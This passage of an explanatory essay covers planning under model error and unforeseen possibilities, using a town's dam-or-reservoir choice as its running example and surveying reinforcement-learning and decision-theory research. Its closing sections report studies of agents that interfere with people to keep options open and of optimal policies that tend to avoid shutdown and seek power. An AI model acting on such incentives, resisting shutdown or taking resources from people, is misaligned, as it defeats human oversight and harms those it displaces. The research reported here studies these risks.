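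New Space Economy cites a 2002 review of long-range American energy forecasts made between 1950 and 1980. The forecasts often underestimated developments outside the forecasters' models, such as the gains in efficiency after the oil embargoes of the 1970s. The review shows how an overestimate of demand could switch the preferred choice from a small power station to a large one, but it does not count how often this happened.

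To settle the dispute, researchers would need scored forecasts of whether discoveries will reverse the ranking of a plan's options. They could collect several hundred plans by water authorities, power companies and similar bodies, each recording the estimated value of at least two options. They would have to include every plan that met these conditions, since selecting famous failures would exaggerate the danger. Forecasters would then give the probability that discoveries in the next 5, 10 or 25 years would reverse each ranking. At the end of each period, reviewers would recalculate the values with the new discoveries included and everything else unchanged.

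Suppose discoveries reversed the order in 20 out of 100 plans. Someone who gave every plan a 20 percent chance of reversal would have a Brier score of 0.16. Someone who gave 60 percent to those 20 plans and 10 percent to the rest would score 0.04. Such a result would show that people can tell which plans are vulnerable without describing the discoveries, and would make Deutsch's objection to such probabilities much harder to maintain. If nobody could beat 0.16, the town would have no way to tell whether its own plan was unusually safe. It could still use the overall rate of 20 percent if that rate stayed fairly stable between periods.

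The same data would help test the symmetry argument for the catch-all. If 15 of the 20 reversals favoured the smaller option that its owners could extend later, the town would have a reason to expect its own surprises to favour the reservoir. Researchers could also check whether an original lead of 6 usually disappears while a lead of 40 survives.

The main difficulty is that reviewers cannot observe how the rejected option would have turned out. If the town builds the dam, they must estimate what the reservoir would have been worth, and their opinions about dams may influence the estimate. They could reduce this problem by comparing similar towns that chose differently, or by having several teams make the estimate without knowing the forecasts. The five-year results would show whether forecasters have any skill at all, long before the 25-year results are available.

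## What planning with a wrong or incomplete model costs

Until somebody collects such records, artificial problems provide the clearest measurements of how much worse a planner does with a bad forecast, because researchers know the truth and can compare it with the planner's model. Many of these problems come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. An agent's model may include everything that matters but have wrong numbers, or it may leave something out. Researchers understand the effects of wrong numbers better than those of omissions.

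### How small errors grow

Suppose the town's engineers expect demand to grow by 2 percent a year, but it grows by 3 percent. Their forecast is 1 percent too low for next year, about 9 percent too low for year 10, and about 32 percent too low for year 40, because each year's forecast builds on the one before. An agent that plans with a learned model has the same problem. It predicts the result of one action, then feeds that prediction back into the model to predict the result of the next, so it carries each error forward.

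Choosing the plan that a model rates highest makes the effect of the model's errors worse. If ten plans are equally good and the model overrates some of them, the plan it ranks first is probably one it overrates. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this planner overfitting. The problem is worst when an agent treats its estimated model as correct and follows whatever policy is best in that model.

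But errors matter only if they change which option the planner picks. *HaM-World* (2026), a paper about an agent that controls simulated machines, uses the rule that if no estimate is off by more than ε, the chosen option is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The dam leads the reservoir by 6, so the town will choose correctly if both estimates are within 3 of the truth. In 600 tests, the paper's agent scored 64 possible sequences of actions and picked the best one only 33 percent of the time. A rival agent did so 15 percent of the time and earned lower rewards, so even a rough ranking can be useful.

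### The best planning horizon

Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that an agent with an inaccurate model can do better by planning with a lower discount factor than the one used to score it, so that it looks less far ahead. The horizon can be measured as 1/(1 − γ), the total weight that a discount factor γ gives to all the steps ahead. It is 100 steps for a factor of 0.99 and 10 steps for a factor of 0.9.

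Let H be the true horizon, h the planning horizon and R the largest reward available in one step. The bound, which Arumugam and colleagues restate in terms of discount factors, then becomes:

loss ≤ (H − h) × R + 2h² × R × e

e = √( ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n )

The loss is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best policy when both are scored with the true discount factor. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. Π is the number of policies that are optimal at the shorter horizon under at least one model of how actions lead to states.

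The first term covers the rewards the agent ignores by not looking further ahead, and it is zero when h equals H. The second term covers errors in the model. It shrinks as the agent collects data, but grows with the square of the planning horizon, because the agent can make an error at each step and each error affects the steps after it. A shorter horizon also lowers Π. An agent that cares only about the next reward has one best policy (ignoring ties), whatever it believes about later states, so errors about those states don't affect its policy.

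Suppose R is 1 and the true horizon is 100 steps. Treating e as the same at every planning horizon, the bound gives these limits on the loss:

| Planning horizon | Ignored rewards | Total if e = 0.01 | Total if e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90 | 92.0 | 90.2 |
| 25 steps | 75 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| 100 steps | 0 | 200.0 | 20.0 |

The limit is lowest at 25 steps with the less accurate model and at the full 100 steps with the more accurate one, which takes about 100 times as much data.

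Arumugam and colleagues repeated one of Jiang's experiments on randomly generated problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The agents estimated their models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random actions, with 1,000 datasets for each number of runs. Agents did best with an intermediate discount factor, and the best factor was higher when they had more data.

The experiment is stronger evidence than the bound, which is very loose. According to the bound, agents in these problems should use the full horizon only after more than 900,000 samples. With as little data as the agents had in the experiment, the bound never falls much below 100, the most that any policy could lose. The bound explains why a shorter horizon can help, but a planner could not use it to choose one.

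Arumugam and colleagues also prove, more generally, that an agent that considers only some policies loses at most what it gives up by ignoring the others, plus twice the model's largest error in valuing any policy it still considers. An agent can therefore reduce its loss from a bad model in other ways. In one experiment, agents planned as if they would take some later actions at random, which stopped them from relying on a precise sequence of events. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and agents with better models needed less of it. The town could likewise prefer a plan that still works if a later council makes some mistakes.

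Planners can also improve a model with data from related tasks. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) study an agent that faces a series of such tasks and models each new one by mixing its own observations with the average from earlier tasks. After many tasks, the weight on that average is about 1/(σ²m + 1), where m is the number of samples of each action in each state, and σ is the largest possible difference between a probability in one task and its average across tasks. With 20 samples, the weight is 83 percent if σ is 0.1 but only 17 percent if σ is 0.5. In a test that gave agents the true average, relying on it more reduced their losses and lengthened their best planning horizon. A town with little data could therefore plan further ahead by using records from similar towns.

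### Longer horizons in learned world models

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what an agent's actions will do. The agent in *HaM-World* imagines many sequences of actions, takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and plans again. It normally looks six steps ahead. Its designers changed only this horizon and measured the total reward on four simulated tasks:

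| Task | Reward at 6 steps | Best reward found | Reward at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 |
| Running like a cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 |
| Reaching a target with an arm | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 |

Looking 20 steps ahead reduced the reward on three of the four tasks, by between 9 and 86 percent, and planning took more than three times as long. On the finger task, the model's prediction error rose from 0.72 after three steps to 11.55 after 20. These results are consistent with the bound, but model error may not explain the whole drop in reward, because the agent tried the same number of sequences at every horizon, and good long sequences are harder to find than good short ones.

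Error also grows at different rates in different models. The rival model's error on the finger task started higher, at 3.48, but reached only 3.90 after 20 steps. Choosing a model for planning therefore requires knowing how its error grows as well as how accurate it is at the next step.

The best horizon also depends on how quickly decisions take effect. In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026) simulated companies that store electricity and sell it when prices rise. Worse forecasts shortened the best horizon for every type of battery. A fast battery can charge and discharge before forecasts become unreliable. Slower forms of storage, such as hydrogen, need longer horizons, so bad forecasts affect them more.

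These findings support part of Popper's case for short-range planning. Even a planner who cares about the distant future can sometimes serve it better by planning as if she cared less about it. However, the agents could rely on short plans because they would soon plan again. The town cannot choose a new dam every year. If it planned only as far as year 15, it would avoid many forecasting errors, but it might reject a good dam because much of the benefit comes late.

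### Learning from the wrong list of models

An agent whose list of models includes the true one can usually hope to find it with more data. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that when the true model is not on the list, Bayesian beliefs settle, under fairly general conditions, on the listed model or models closest to the truth. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also defines the "pseudo-true" parameter.

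Suppose the town thinks that the chance of a dry year is either 20 percent or 50 percent, and considers the two models equally likely. The real chance is 30 percent. A back-up supply costs 25 a year and prevents a loss of 100 in each dry year, so the town should buy it. The table shows what the town does if dry years arrive at exactly their true rate:

| Evidence | Probability of the 20 percent model | Estimated chance of a dry year | Buys the back-up? |
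|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 35% | Yes |
| 12 dry years in 40 | 90% | 23% | No |
| 30 dry years in 100 | 99.6% | 20% | No |

The town starts with the right decision, but what it learns from the record leads it to switch to the wrong one, which costs it an average of 5 a year. It applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout, but the rule compares the listed models only with one another, and the 20 percent model predicts the record better than the only other one listed.

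The town could catch this mistake by checking whether its favourite model fits the record well enough, not just better than the other. If the chance of a dry year were 20 percent, a century would contain 30 or more dry years only about 1 percent of the time. Such a poor fit suggests that a model is missing, but doesn't show which one to add.

Sometimes a planner's own actions prevent it from seeing such evidence. Suppose a town can draw its water from a river or a deep well. It knows that the river meets its needs in 60 percent of years. It thinks the well would meet them in either 30 or 40 percent of years, but the true figure is 80 percent. The river is better under both models, so the town never uses the well and never sees that both are wrong.

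The town would not pay for a trial of the well either. As in Good's theorem, evidence has value only if some possible result would change the choice, and under the town's models no result from the well could make it the better source. The town can act consistently on its beliefs for a century, see nothing that contradicts them, and still run short of water twice as often as it needs to.

### Choosing with no trusted model

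A planner who suspects that all her models are wrong can build this suspicion into her choice. The economists Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci propose a way to do so in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. The planner starts with a set Q of models that she takes seriously, and also considers probabilities outside it. In the version that measures mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, she values an option as:

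V(option) = minₚ [ EUₚ(option) + λ × min D(p‖q) ]

EUₚ is the expected utility under probabilities p, and the inner minimum is over the models q in Q. The formula chooses p to minimise the option's expected utility plus a penalty for moving away from the planner's models. The penalty depends on λ, which measures her confidence in those models. If λ is very high, she considers only the models in Q and uses the worst of them for the option. If λ is close to zero, she considers only the option's worst outcome.

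Suppose the town has one model, with a 60 percent chance of high demand, and sets λ at 100. For the dam, the minimum is at about a 40 percent chance of high demand. The dam's expected utility is then about 52.2 and the penalty adds 7.9, so the dam is worth 60.1. The same calculation gives 61.5 for the reservoir, so the town should build that. With λ at 200, the dam is worth 64.1 and the reservoir 61.8. The ranking changes when λ is about 124.

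The town can use this method without saying how its model is wrong, but it has to choose λ, and the evidence may not favour 100 over 200. The method also guards only against errors that make an option worse than it looks.

It also does not cover possibilities missing from the list. The planner can change the probabilities of listed states, but the divergence is infinite for any p that gives positive probability to a state that has zero probability under every model in Q. A state that nobody has listed does not appear in the calculation. The town can therefore protect itself against an overestimate of demand, but not specifically against a toxic lake that nobody has thought of.

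### Searching for missing actions

Halpern and colleagues study an agent that knows some actions may be missing from its list and can take a special action, "explore", which may reveal a new one. D(j, t) is the probability that the t-th attempt in a given state reveals a new action, given that j actions are still missing and all earlier attempts there failed. How this probability changes with repeated failure depends on the kind of search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it as she rules out places, whereas someone looking for a mathematical proof may come to doubt that it exists. If the agent tests a finite set of possibilities at random, the probability stays the same.

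Whether the agent can learn to act almost as well as possible depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities when one action is missing:

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …

If this sum is infinite, an algorithm exists that learns near-optimal behaviour. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in every problem that fits what the agent knows, provided that a missing action could be better than the known ones. (When there is only one state, the second result uses the actual number of missing actions in place of 1.)

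"Near-optimal" here means that, for any chosen margin and probability of failure, the agent's average reward eventually comes within that margin of a benchmark, with at most that probability of failing to do so. The benchmark is the best long-run average reward among policies that reach their own long-run average reasonably quickly.

The table shows how likely the agent is to be still searching for a single missing action under three assumptions about D:

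| Probability of success on attempt t | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

In the first two rows the sum is infinite, and the agent will almost certainly find the action if it keeps looking. In the last row the sum is finite, and the agent has a 50 percent chance of never finding it. Halpern and colleagues use this case to show that other knowledge need not help. Their agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward it would bring, but it still cannot improve on those odds.

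The time needed to learn depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum over T attempts grows at least as fast as log T, the agent can learn in polynomial time, which computer scientists usually treat as manageable. If it grows only as fast as log log T, learning can take exponential time.

The algorithm assumes that any action it has not tried enough will yield the highest possible reward, which leads it to try that action. In each state, it also explores until the discovery probabilities of its attempts add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is its current estimate of the number of states and δ is the accepted risk. With one state, a 5 percent risk and a constant 5 percent chance of discovery per attempt, this takes 88 attempts. The algorithm does not need the number of states or actions in advance, because it starts with low estimates and raises them.

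It does need to know D. Engineers controlling a model helicopter, for example, can list all the possible settings and work out the chance that a random test finds a useful one. The town has no such list of possible inventions. A record of past research might suggest how often studies of water supply succeed. But the answer depends on whether the chance falls like 1/(t + 1) or like 1/(t + 1)², and a short record may fit both.

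An agent's success can also depend on knowing how many actions it might be missing. Halpern and colleagues assume that new actions are no harder to find when more of them are missing. They also give a case where this assumption fails, in which an agent can find every action if it knows the maximum number. If it doesn't know the maximum, it can never tell whether its search has failed because nothing is left or because a great deal is left. However long it searches, the true problem may be one in which it has at least a 90 percent chance of earning no more than a tenth of the best reward.

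A search may be worthwhile even if it cannot guarantee near-optimal results. Suppose that finding cheap desalination before the town builds would raise the value of its best plan from 68 to 78, that each study costs 0.5, and that study number t has a 1/(t + 1)² chance of success if the earlier ones fail. After two failures, the third study has an expected gain of 10/16, or about 0.63, which is more than it costs. If that fails too, the fourth has an expected gain of only 0.4. The town should therefore pay for up to three studies, which together have a 37.5 percent chance of success. It can use expected utility in this way to decide when to stop searching, provided that it can estimate the chance and value of success.

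### Missing variables and expert advice

An agent may also be unaware of a feature of its situation that affects what it should do. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019), the agent learns about missing actions and features from an expert, who interrupts when the agent performs badly enough. The expert might say that another action, which the agent may not have known about, would have been better in the last step.

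An agent can use contradictions to discover that its model is missing a feature. If the expert recommends different actions on Monday and Tuesday, though the two situations look identical to the agent, the agent concludes that they differ in some way it has not noticed and asks how. It also asks for help when it gets different rewards in situations that look the same. A town without an expert could also look for contradictions. If two similar dry summers have very different effects on the water supply, the town's model is probably missing something.

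When the agent learns of a new feature, it gives some probability to models in which the feature matters and keeps the relative probabilities of its older models, much as in reverse Bayesianism. This means it doesn't have to start again after each discovery. Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's shortfall eventually falls to the level the expert will tolerate if every feature matters to the best policy.

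In the smaller of two simulated tests, a robot had to fetch coffee but at first knew only how to move and whether its owner had coffee. The larger test was a factory with 14 actions, 14 features and 774,144 combinations of state and action. The agent learned near-optimal behaviour in both, and did so faster than a version that discarded its old knowledge after each discovery. With a more tolerant expert, the coffee robot never learned to fetch an umbrella, because the penalty for getting wet was so small that the expert did not step in.

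The expert in these tests knows the true problem completely, cooperates and never makes a mistake. The method therefore helps an agent learn what somebody else already knows, but it can't reveal discoveries that nobody has made. It might have helped the planners of Iceland's first hydropower plant, for example, because a few scientists already understood the greenhouse effect.

### Suspecting a missing cause

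A planner with no expert may still suspect that her model leaves out a cause. This awareness of unawareness, which some economists call introspective unawareness, matters especially in causal models. These models describe what would happen if somebody intervened, and a missing cause can make them wrong about interventions even if they have predicted every observation correctly.

Suppose towns with water meters use less water than towns without them, and a town council concludes that meters save water. Even if the pattern is perfectly reliable, some unknown feature of the metered towns might lead them both to install meters and to use less water, in which case meters would save nothing. A metering programme is worth 10 to the town if the council is right and −10 if it is wrong. If the council thinks it has a 70 percent chance of being right, the programme has an expected value of 4.

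A trial in one district costs 1 and would show whether meters work. The council would go ahead only if they did, so the trial and the choice that follows are together worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. The council should therefore pay for the trial, even though it cannot name the cause that might make its model wrong.

The council can make this calculation because a new causal theory would matter to the decision only through whether the programme works. If a new theory also suggested better programmes, the trial would be worth more, but the council could not say how much more without judging options it has not thought of. It would then need a catch-all, which is difficult to value.

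### Meeting new states

An agent may also arrive in a state it did not know existed, and it then needs an initial estimate of that state's value. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the average value of the known states. If the known states are worth 100, 70, 50 and 20, the new one starts at 60, and the agent revises this estimate as it gains experience.

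They measure the result by regret, here meaning the agent's total shortfall compared with an agent that knew all the states and the best policy from the start. The agent lives through T episodes of H steps each and returns to the same starting point after every episode. With S states and A actions, its regret is, with high probability, at most of the order of:

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

The bound omits logarithmic factors. For large T, it grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends towards zero. Quadrupling the number of episodes roughly halves the upper bound on that average. The first two terms match the bound for a similar algorithm that knows every state from the start, and the last term accounts for having to discover states.

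The proof relies on strong assumptions. One, which Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition, is that unknown states are very likely to be no better than the average known state. The agent's estimates must start high enough to encourage exploration, and without this condition the average might be too low. They describe the average as a neutral starting point for an agent with no information, but the condition is a substantial claim about the unknown. Someone who expects most discoveries to be improvements, as Deutsch does, would have reason to reject it.

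They also assume that every action has at least a small chance of leading from any state to any other. The agent will therefore probably meet every state within the first √T episodes (for example, the first 100 out of 10,000), and no mistake is permanent. The set of actions is fixed, so the result applies better to a harm like the toxic lake than to a new option like desalination.

### What planners must know about the unknown

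Research on wrong numbers and research on missing possibilities ask the planner to know different things:

| Method or result | Problem with the model | What the planner must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter planning horizon | Wrong probabilities | A full list of states and actions, and the rewards |
| Bayesian learning from wrong models | The true model is missing | A list of the outcomes that the data can show |
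| Caution about misspecification | Wrong probabilities | A full list of states and a level of confidence in the models |
| "Explore" action | Missing actions | The chance that each attempt finds something |
| Expert advice | Missing actions and features | Access to somebody who knows them |
| Trial of a causal model | A missing cause | The chance that the model is wrong and the cost if it is |
| Average value for new states | Missing states | Reason to think that they are no better than average and that no mistake is permanent |

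Planners can use any of the methods for missing possibilities without describing what is missing. This counts against the claim that they must foresee a discovery's content to allow for it. But each method requires some other knowledge about the unknown, such as how often searches succeed or whether surprises tend to be good or bad. The town may have some evidence about this from other towns, though probably less for a new technology than for a familiar kind of dam.

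The guarantees for learning agents also depend on the agent getting repeated chances. Zhu and colleagues' agent returns to its starting point after each episode, and the average reward that Halpern and colleagues use gives little weight to early mistakes if the agent can recover from them. If it cannot, Halpern and colleagues' guarantee may mean very little, because their benchmark scores each policy from its worst starting state. If one state is a trap that no policy can escape, even the best policy gets the trap's low score, so an agent that fell into the trap on its first day would still meet the benchmark. A town that floods its valley for a dam may likewise be unable to reverse the decision when it learns of something better.

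## Keeping options open in place of foresight

A town that fears an irreversible mistake might make sure it can use whichever discoveries arrive instead of trying to foresee them. This seems to require less knowledge than a 40-year forecast, but the town still has to decide which options to keep and how much to pay for them.

### The value of waiting

Suppose the town can postpone building anything until it knows whether demand is high or low. It would then build the dam under high demand, for a value of 100, and the reservoir under low demand, for a value of 50. The expected value of waiting is:

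0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80

Building the dam now is worth 68, so the town should wait if the delay costs less than 12. If the town will not know the level of demand until year 15, waiting is better only if each year without new water costs less than 0.8.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this reasoning into environmental economics, as did Claude Henry in the same year. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the gain from delaying an irreversible choice until the planner knows more. According to the OECD, planners need to allow for it when outcomes are uncertain, the choice is irreversible and they have a chance to learn more. If the town could remove the dam at no cost, or did not expect to learn anything new, it would have no reason to wait.

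The town's quasi-option value is 12, which equals the value of the information if waiting is free. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the two values are distinct, though one bounds the other. If the delay costs 5, waiting is worth 75 with the chance to learn and 63 without it, so the quasi-option value is still 12. But building the dam at once is worth 68, so the information adds only 7 to the value of the town's best plan.

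Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that news arrives whether or not anyone builds. This is reasonable for news about demand, but the town might have to fill a lake to discover that algae can poison it. In that case, the town would learn more from a small test lake than from waiting. Building may also not be the only irreversible choice. The OECD notes that money spent on specialised equipment can be as hard to recover as a lost landscape. If the town waits, houses may spread across the valley until nobody can build a dam there.

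The general calculation is:

V(wait) = Σ P(news) × (value of the best option given that news) − cost of delay

The town must list every piece of news it might receive, with a probability and a best response for each. Its list has only two entries, high demand and low demand, so the figure of 80 does not account for desalination. An unforeseen discovery could also make the gain smaller than 12. If people found new uses for a lake that added 40 to the dam's value at either level of demand, the dam would be the best choice in both cases and learning the demand would be worth nothing.

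As in Good's theorem, waiting cannot lower the town's expected result if the delay causes no loss and keeps every option available, even when the town cannot list what it might learn. But delay usually causes some loss, and the town cannot tell whether the benefit of waiting exceeds that loss without knowing roughly how large the benefit is. If the town added a catch-all category for unlisted news, it would again have to give that category a probability and a value.

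### Preferences over menus

An economist might try to obtain those numbers from the way people choose. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. He assumed that nobody prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it. He also assumed that if adding an item to a menu brings no benefit, adding it to a larger menu brings none either. He proved that people with such preferences act as if they were unsure of their own future tastes. For a finite number of items, their value for a menu can take the form:

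V(menu) = Σ (highest u(x, s) among the items x on the menu)

The sum is over states s, each a possible future taste, and u(x, s) is the utility of item x to someone with that taste.

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, describe a diner who does not yet know whether she will want salad or steak. Suppose that in one state salad is worth 10 to her and steak 4, and in the other the values are reversed. Summed across the two states, a menu with only one of the dishes is worth 14, and a menu with both is worth 20. She would therefore give up something to keep both available.

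In 1992 Kreps proposed reading his theorem as a model of unforeseen contingencies, according to Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001). A resident of the town may be unable to name any reason why she would later reject the dam. If she would still pay to keep the reservoir site available, she acts as if there were a state in which she preferred the reservoir. The economist infers the list of states from her choices, so she does not have to supply one. Nehring (1999) combines this approach with an ordinary list of states. The town could list the possible levels of demand, specify which menu of options each plan would leave at each level, and use residents' preference for larger menus to represent all other contingencies.

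The inferred states describe her choices but need not correspond to anything that could happen. In Kreps's original model, several different sets of states can fit the same choices. Probabilities and tastes are also hard to separate. A 50 percent chance of a state in which the reservoir is better by 6 contributes as much to her choice as a 25 percent chance of one in which it is better by 12. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, observes that existing versions of the model cannot distinguish such cases. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, prove that a liking for larger menus can also be represented as extreme pessimism about one's future tastes, so her choices do not show whether she is averaging over the states or preparing for the worst.

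Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini removed some of this freedom by adding lotteries to the menus, which makes the set of states essentially unique. But the states still describe only the resident's attitude, not what will happen, because a nervous resident and a well-informed one could have the same preferences over menus and therefore the same inferred states.

Ahn and Sarver suggest comparing the states inferred from someone's choice of menu with what she later chooses from it. If the two match, she correctly anticipated her own choices. Their theory also covers people who completely overlook a state that later occurs. An overlooked state has no effect on the choice of menu, so the economist can detect it only when the person chooses from the menu. For the town, this could be after it has built the dam.

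A menu can also include only things that people can already name. The resident can have unforeseen reasons for preferring the reservoir to the dam, but she cannot ask the town to keep a place for a plant that nobody has invented. Kreps's approach therefore handles unexpected reasons for choosing a known option better than it handles new options, which are central to Deutsch's argument.

### What flexibility costs

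The most obvious drawback of keeping options open is delay, but the town also gives up the benefits of commitment. Suppose a company would build a factory worth 15 to the town, but only if the council commits to the dam today. The dam would then be worth 83, more than the 80 the town could expect from free waiting. People also sometimes simply prefer fewer options. Someone trying to stop smoking may prefer a house without cigarettes, a preference that Kreps's first assumption rules out.

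Keeping an option open may take options away from other people. If the council keeps the valley empty for a possible dam, the landowners lose the option of building there. The comparison of 80 with 68 leaves out their loss unless the town includes it among the outcomes.

The town also has to recognise a specific option to keep it open. It might reserve land beside the reservoir for an extension, but it has no reason to reserve land on the coast if it has never heard of desalination. Money in the bank, spare pipes and skilled engineers are the closest the town can come to keeping unknown options open, because they are useful for many projects that nobody has thought of yet. But the town still has to decide how much water to go without today to have more of these resources, and this depends on how useful it expects them to be.

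### Agents that keep future tasks achievable

Designers of AI agents have a similar problem, because they cannot list everything an agent should leave alone. An agent told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way if nobody has given it a reason not to. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) proposes rewarding the agent for keeping later tasks achievable. Breaking the vase would then reduce the agent's reward, because it could no longer put flowers in it.

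The agent receives its usual reward for the current task, plus an extra reward for how easily it could reach other states afterwards. It gives every state the same probability of being the goal of the next task. A goal N steps away counts as γᴺ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a goal 10 steps away counts as about 0.90, and one the agent can no longer reach counts as zero.

An older approach rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state. This does not discourage further damage if the task itself requires an irreversible step. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, which loses it the whole reward for reversibility, so setting fire to the kitchen would not reduce its reward any further. An agent rewarded for being able to complete many possible future tasks would still lose reward by starting a fire, because the fire would prevent more of those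 tasks.

The extra reward gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. If a person eats some food, every future task that involves the food becomes impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away first. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. In a simple version with two states, food present and food eaten, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has this incentive unless it considers a task that needs the food gone at least 100 times as likely as one that needs it there.

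The remedy is a baseline policy, which describes what would happen by default, for example if the agent did nothing. The agent gets credit only for tasks that would also have been achievable under the baseline. In a deterministic environment, if the agent could reach a goal in 10 steps but would have needed 50 under the baseline, the goal counts as 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, instead of 0.90. Taking the food no longer brings any reward, because the person would have eaten it under the baseline.

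Krakovna and colleagues tested these rewards in small grid worlds. In the first, the agent could take sushi from a conveyor belt before a person ate it. In the others, it could reach its goal faster by breaking a vase or pushing boxes into places from which it could not move them. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per run:

| Extra reward | Takes sushi | Breaks vase | Traps single box | Traps boxes in a two-box puzzle |
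|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from agents that calculated the values of future tasks exactly. Exact calculation used too much memory in a larger puzzle with three boxes. An approximate version with a neural network could handle that puzzle, but still trapped about one box per run.

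The designers have to supply the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues leave how to choose it for later work. When the baseline starts also matters. In one of their examples, an agent must open a door to leave a house, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The agent has a reason to close the door if the baseline starts at the beginning of the task, but not if it restarts at every step, because restarting makes the broken vase the default as soon as the door is open.

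With this method, designers don't have to list side effects, but the method needs a set of future tasks, and the agent can draw these only from the states in its model. If the model records the positions of objects but not air quality, the agent has no reason to avoid polluting the air.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot that prepares for later tasks in a similar way. A planner that considered only the current task put an unwanted block in the blue area, then had to move it again when the next task required that space. The anticipatory planner put the block elsewhere the first time, which took slightly more effort. It could prepare for later tasks because they came from a known set.

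### When keeping options open means seeking power

The agent that takes the sushi keeps more futures available for itself and fewer for the diner. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments, keeping options open is the best policy for most of the goals an agent might have, even when the agent gets no special reward for flexibility.

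Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can either let somebody shut it down or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms does in the other four. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a general version in which "most" means at least half of the ways to swap rewards between states, not counting ties. They also prove a version that holds for any discount factor, but it requires one action to offer a copy of everything the other offers.

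They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is what the best policy would earn from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and the expectation is over the reward functions the agent might have. The first factor keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. If each final state has a random reward between 0 and 1 and the agent stays forever in the one it enters, its power is 1/2 with one final state, 2/3 with a choice of two, and 3/4 with three.

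This is almost what the future-task reward measures without a baseline, since both average the value of the best policy over many possible goals. Rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks achievable therefore rewards it for power in this sense. A baseline limits the problem because the agent gains nothing from having more control than it would have had by default.

Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise average reward would tend to avoid shutdown. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with a discount factor close to 1 would also tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Their theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that fully observes the state, and an optimal policy. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to nearly optimal policies.

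Even in their model, more power is not always better. In one example, an action leading to a power of 3/4 is a detour for most goals, so it is the best choice with a probability of only 1/3. An alternative leading to a power of 2/3 is best with a probability of 2/3.

Another of their examples resembles the town's problem. An agent can go left, where there are two final states, or right, where there are three. Two of those on the right are so hard to find that the agent will almost certainly never learn of them. As far as it knows, going left gives a power of 2/3 and going right only 1/2, so it goes left to keep its options open. With full knowledge it would go right, for a power of 3/4. Unawareness can therefore mislead a planner who preserves options, just as it can mislead one who maximises expected utility.

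An agent that preserves options can be useful or dangerous, depending largely on whose options it preserves. Turner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents that maximised people's control over their surroundings behaved helpfully, and agents that minimised that control behaved like opponents. A designer who chooses the first kind of agent still has to decide which people count and which of their options matter.

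### Objections to counting options

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems give little support to the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. Power can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support the fear, someone would have to show that many agents would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

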